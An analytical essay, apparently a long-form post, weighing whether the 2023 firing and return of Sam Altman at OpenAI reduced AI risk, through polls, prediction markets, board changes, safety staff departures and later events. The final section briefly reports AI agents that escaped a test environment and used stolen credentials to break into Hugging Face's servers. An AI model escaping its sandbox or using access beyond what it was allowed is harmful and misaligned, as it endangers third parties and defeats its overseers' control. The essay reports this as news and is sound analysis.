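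OpenAI published only that summary, so outsiders can't see how WilmerHale reached its conclusions. Ronan Farrow, one of the two reporters on the New Yorker investigation, said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the directors who fired Altman had demanded the review as a condition of leaving. He contrasted the review with WilmerHale's published reports on Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of pages. Some people at OpenAI had told him they felt things had been covered up or deliberately left undocumented.

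Altman rejects the accusations and told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He has also said that he was ready to accept the firing until other people fought back. If true, this would count against Gloor's view that Altman would have used any warning to organise resistance. But according to *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter's digest of the New Yorker investigation, the magazine's reporting differs from his account.

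The board had better reasons than Pace supposed, but it still fell short of the safeguards that Gloor wanted. Toner described "no one single cause" rather than a smoking gun, and as far as Sutskever knew, the directors didn't question the witnesses named in the memo. They also had evidence they could have shown Shear and the staff, which makes their silence more puzzling. One likely reason is that publishing the memo would have exposed Murati as its main source just after they had put her in charge.

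A remark by Toner did further damage. When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, she replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. The reply makes sense for a nonprofit that exists to make AGI safe, since it might have to give up its company to do so. But Sutskever, who also wanted Altman removed, thought it was plainly wrong in the circumstances. Employees with careers and shares at stake must have heard it as proof that the board didn't care what happened to them.

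### The standing of AI safety advocates since 2023

The technology industry's early reaction was about as bad as Bloom feared. Investors and founders condemned the board almost unanimously on Twitter, and many blamed effective altruism as a whole. Some of the industry's hostility to AI safety lasted, and by the 2026 midterm elections AI companies and their backers were funding campaign groups to oppose strict regulation.

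The wider public moved in the other direction. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. In the midterms, the industry's campaign groups did badly and groups that favoured AI safety did well, Transformer reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*.

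These results make it hard to believe that the board permanently ruined the cause, but they provide little evidence about whether it did any harm. The polls measured worry about AI, which isn't the same as trust in the people who warned about it. Candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, an analysis by WilmerHale, the firm that had reviewed the firing. AI had also become far more capable since 2023, which gave people plenty of reasons to worry that had nothing to do with Altman or Toner.

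An open letter from July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, comes closer to testing Bloom's story, because its signatories worked in the industry he expected to stop listening. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. That many were evidently willing to back a cautious proposal in public. But the industry had hired a great many people since 2023, and nobody knows how many more would have signed, or how much sooner, if the board had never fired Altman.

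## How did Altman's return change the answer?

Thirty-six hours after the conversation, one of the speakers added a last line to *Dialogue on the Claim*: "Well that model sure got downweighted quickly." OpenAI had announced that Altman was coming back, so Microsoft would not slow him down. This removed the benefit that Wentworth had weighed against the lasting damage to the AI safety community's reputation.

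The poll's three other supporters were Charlie Steiner, Oliver Sourbut and Thane Ruthenis, and at least two of them changed their minds in the comments. One had expected that replacing Altman would remove a source of racing, slow OpenAI down while it reorganised, and set a precedent for turning a company towards safety. He had also thought the staff's loyalty to Altman was mostly an illusion. After Altman's return, he "softly" reversed his position. He thought the reputational harm might now be the main effect, and that AI risk would become a tribal political issue sooner because of the affair.

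Another supporter had assumed that the board probably had plausible reasons and would win a pyrrhic victory. He now doubted both, especially the victory, and expected the overall effect to be harmful. He needn't have doubted the reasons so soon, since the board had Sutskever's memo, but good reasons wouldn't have supported his earlier conclusion about the outcome.

### Bad news and new harm

The supporter who tentatively reversed his position still thought trying to remove Altman had been a good idea. He thought the weekend had strengthened the case for it by showing how well Altman could manipulate people and how readily OpenAI's staff conformed. These two opinions are compatible because events can reveal problems at OpenAI without causing new harm.

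He said Ruthenis had explained this distinction more clearly. Ruthenis thought the weekend had ended two hopes people held: that Altman privately took AI risk seriously, and that OpenAI's unusual structure would restrain the profit motive. Ruthenis also thought both hopes had been false all along.

The distinction is hard to apply because revealing a risk can also change it. If a government learned from the crisis that it couldn't rely on AI companies to govern themselves, and then regulated them sooner, the revelation would have reduced the risk. The revelation could also increase the risk, for example by showing other chief executives how to defeat their boards.

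### Did the board ever have power over Altman?

Before the deal, one reader worried that Altman would return and that less safety-minded directors would replace the board. The reader expected some people to say that nothing had been lost, because a board that can't fire its chief executive never had much power. Someone replied that they would interpret it that way. The first reader thought the directors had probably made mistakes and would otherwise have kept some influence over OpenAI.

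Another commenter described the board's power as its formal authority multiplied by the probability Altman assigned to the board using it successfully. If Altman thought the board had a 60% chance of winning a fight, he would avoid doing things that might start one, and the board would influence him without acting. Once the board had fought and lost, he knew he could win, so the same formal authority no longer deterred him.

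This seems like the right measure of the loss, because the outcome wasn't obvious in advance. For much of that weekend, prediction markets put the chance of Altman's return below 50%. If people with money or reputation at stake were unsure, Altman probably wasn't certain either. So the board had some power and lost much of it by failing.

How much the board lost depends on how long its power to remove Altman would have lasted. One commenter suspected that this power was already declining, since a prudent chief executive would have been building up other support, and that a last attempt to use it might have been worthwhile. Another thought the decisive mistake was making Altman chief executive, because OpenAI's controls might have worked on somebody less able to fight back. The formula also describes only one board at one time. A later board with a well-documented case and the staff's trust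 could have better odds, and Altman would have to take that into account.

### Vollmer's prediction market

Jonas Vollmer, who had worked for several effective altruist organisations, put the question to forecasters on Manifold, where people bet play money. His market, *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?* (2023), would be settled a year later by a majority vote between "reduced" and "increased" in a poll of people he considered trustworthy. He said the question covered the whole chain of events that the firing set off, so Altman's return wouldn't cancel the market.

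An early trade moved the price from 32% to 31%, and by September 2024 it stood at 20%, with 526 traders. Traders therefore saw about a one-in-five chance that the poll would favour "reduced". Their estimate of the chance that risk had actually fallen may differ, because they had to guess whom Vollmer would ask. He said he might survey people at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that many AI safety researchers use. Those people belonged to the group whose reputation had suffered, and Wentworth had warned that people exaggerate the importance of their own group's loss of status.

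A commenter on the dialogue had linked to a "market on the primary claim", probably Vollmer's. The two questions differ slightly. The dialogue was about existential risk from AGI, while Vollmer wrote only "AI risk", and one trader asked whether he meant extinction.

The most persistent argument that the firing reduced risk was that the public drama had drawn governments' attention. A trader argued that without it, the industry would have dismissed later resignations by safety staff as doomers being doomers. The trader also thought the old board had no better options, because it would slowly have lost control anyway. Others replied that the directors could have added new members to gain time, or waited until they had more concrete behaviour to cite. One sceptic also doubted that the firing had contributed much to government interest, given ChatGPT's popularity and Britain's AI Safety Summit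 a few weeks earlier.

The sceptics have the stronger argument in that exchange. Governments were already paying attention in November 2023. The old board's weak position is a reason to doubt that it could have achieved much by waiting, but it is hardly evidence that losing in public did any good.

### Was Altman about to take over the board?

In *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander discussed Vollmer's market and gave two readings of the outcome. In the pessimistic one, which he called very strong, everything was back where it had started, except that AI companies had turned against effective altruists and people worried about safety. In the optimistic one, which he thought weaker, the directors had stopped Altman from seizing control of the board and getting rid of the nonprofit. They had removed him from the board and started a new one that might include some people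 who cared about safety, or at least about the nonprofit's social purpose. Alexander suspected that this was what the directors thought they were doing, and that "the big PR defeat outshone the ambiguous business victory".

The two readings use different baselines. After Altman's return, the firing looks worse than even a passive board, the comparison one of the poll's supporters had used, because Toner and McCauley would have kept their seats on such a board. Alexander can read the outcome optimistically only by assuming that a passive board would soon have lost them anyway.

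Gwern argued for that assumption in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced. If Altman had expelled Toner, he would have had a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint a friendly director and then more of them, giving him a "full, perpetual board majority". Gwern thought both sides understood this and so had been unable to agree on new directors.

The vote count makes this possible but far from certain. With Toner gone, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have outvoted D'Angelo and McCauley by three to two. But removing her against her will took four votes out of six, so Altman would have needed D'Angelo or McCauley as well as Sutskever. Altman may have believed he had Sutskever's vote, but he probably didn't, since Sutskever had been collecting evidence against him for about a year. Altman could still have pressed Toner to resign or gradually won over the board, so the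 optimistic reading is still possible, but it requires more to go right for him than Gwern's comment suggests.

### The new board and Microsoft's seat

The deal that ended the crisis gave OpenAI three directors who were supposed to choose a larger board: D'Angelo, former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Bret Taylor, who had chaired Twitter's board during its sale to Elon Musk. Alexander wondered whether D'Angelo would bring in two people concerned about safety, Taylor two concerned about profit, and Summers some tiebreakers. Alternatively, all three might be moderates who were good at running boards, and the forecasters he cited leaned towards that explanation.

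Altman returned to the board in March 2024, and three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. None of the three was known for work on AI risk. A special committee of the board had just declared its "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, according to a statement quoted on Manifold's *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI's Superalignment team at the end of 2024?* Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who studies AI safety, joined that August and later chaired the board's safety committee. Alexander was partly right about who would join, but the benefit he had in mind, a board without Altman, lasted less than four months.

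Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board after the crisis. This is the clearest example of something the firing caused, because Microsoft had been given only one minute's notice of Altman's removal. Microsoft gave up the role in July 2024, while competition regulators were looking at its relationship with OpenAI. Apple had been due to take a similar role, but OpenAI decided to have no observers, according to a Bloomberg report quoted on Manifold's *Will OpenAI have another public board issue before 2025?* Microsoft's role lasted only about eight months and carried no vote, so it can't have changed existential risk much.

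### Sutskever and the safety staff

For one commenter, the answer depended on whether Sutskever would end up sufficiently in charge of a leading AGI project. This had seemed borderline before the firing. It would have become more likely if Altman had gone and OpenAI had stayed intact, but once the staff revolted it seemed less likely than ever. Someone replied that this matters only if you think Sutskever is among the best people to lead such a project. The replier thought he was, and believed Sutskever had been gradually fixing defects in OpenAI's original superalignment plan.

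Sutskever lost his board seat in the deal. In January 2024 Altman said he wasn't sure of the exact status of Sutskever's employment, and in May Sutskever left. He then founded a much smaller company, Safe Superintelligence, so he does lead an AGI project, but OpenAI lost whatever restraint he had provided. His failed attempt to remove Altman almost certainly hastened his departure. Still, it's hard to imagine him staying for many years under a man he had long wanted to remove, and he would have needed much more power to be in charge. Sutskever seems to doubt that someone like him could get that power. In his 2025 deposition he predicted that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good with power, and that it would be very hard for a saint to get there.

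Jan Leike left in the same week. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", The Next Web reported. OpenAI then dissolved the superalignment team, which it had promised 20% of its computing power the year before. Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024, and his team ended too. The superalignment team's successor, Mission Alignment, lasted 16 months before OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and made its leader "chief futurist". By then, OpenAI's heads of safety had left often enough for Gizmodo to joke about it.

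The most recent case is disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI replied that it hadn't disbanded the team, and that the researchers responsible for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to its head of safety. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that OpenAI did not dispute that senior people in existing teams now had these responsibilities. Moving the work into product and research teams might give it more influence, but it also leaves fewer people whose only job is to raise objections.

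Much of this would probably have happened without the firing. Safety researchers had left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time, and competition gave the company reasons to favour products regardless of who was on its board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former AI governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about the changing culture began before November 2023, but that the removal of three directors focused on AGI safety had more or less settled the matter for him. His account fits a company that was already moving in this direction, where the failed firing convinced some of the people resisting the change that they had lost.

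### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit own shares in the business without controlling it. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. A revised structure took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of a new for-profit company, and Microsoft received 27%.

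Shares matter less here than the right to choose directors. The Foundation appoints the company's board and can remove its members, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model, so on paper the nonprofit is still in charge. Microsoft has no such rights despite its slightly larger stake. But almost all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, and the Foundation's powers would mean very little if just a few people agreed not to use them. The formula from the comments applies here too, because the formal authority survived but nobody outside can tell how likely Altman thinks the board is to use it against him.

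OpenAI would almost certainly have tried to restructure even without the firing, because it needed far more money than investors would provide under the old limits on their profits. The firing probably made investors more insistent, because it showed them that a nonprofit board could put an $86 billion company at risk in an afternoon. But the nonprofit kept control largely because two attorneys general had legal power over it, and they would have had that power even if Altman had taken over the board in 2023. This further weakens Alexander's optimistic reading, because the takeover he imagined might not have been enough to get rid of the nonprofit.

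Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $44 million, went to court to reverse its shift toward commerce. He sued in February 2024, moved the case to a federal court that August, and later asked for Altman's removal from the board. On 18 May 2026 the jury decided for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had sued too late, so it didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The judge had kept existential risk out of the trial.

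Musk sued only three months after the firing, so the claim rejected in the verdict as too old must have been about much earlier events. He might therefore have sued without the crisis, although it gave him publicity and some useful witnesses. One trader in Vollmer's market had counted the lawsuit as a reason to think that risk had fallen, since it would bring more scrutiny. The trial did bring out a good deal of testimony, but it left Altman in charge.

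### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published its report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

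The three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the three wrote in the letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They feared the dismissals would discourage others from speaking up.

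OpenAI responded with a public statement and an internal memo, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). In the statement, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026). OpenAI denied that it dismissed the three over safety concerns or for speaking out, but it didn't say what information they had mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used it as an excuse.

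This is hard to blame on a boardroom fight three years earlier. Companies often dismiss people over confidential information, and the escape of the agents had put OpenAI under pressure that nobody could have foreseen in 2023. Altman's firing may have mattered more to what the researchers could do next. A board that still included Toner and McCauley would probably have wanted to know exactly what the three had shared with METR, and Altman would have had some reason to worry about how it would react.
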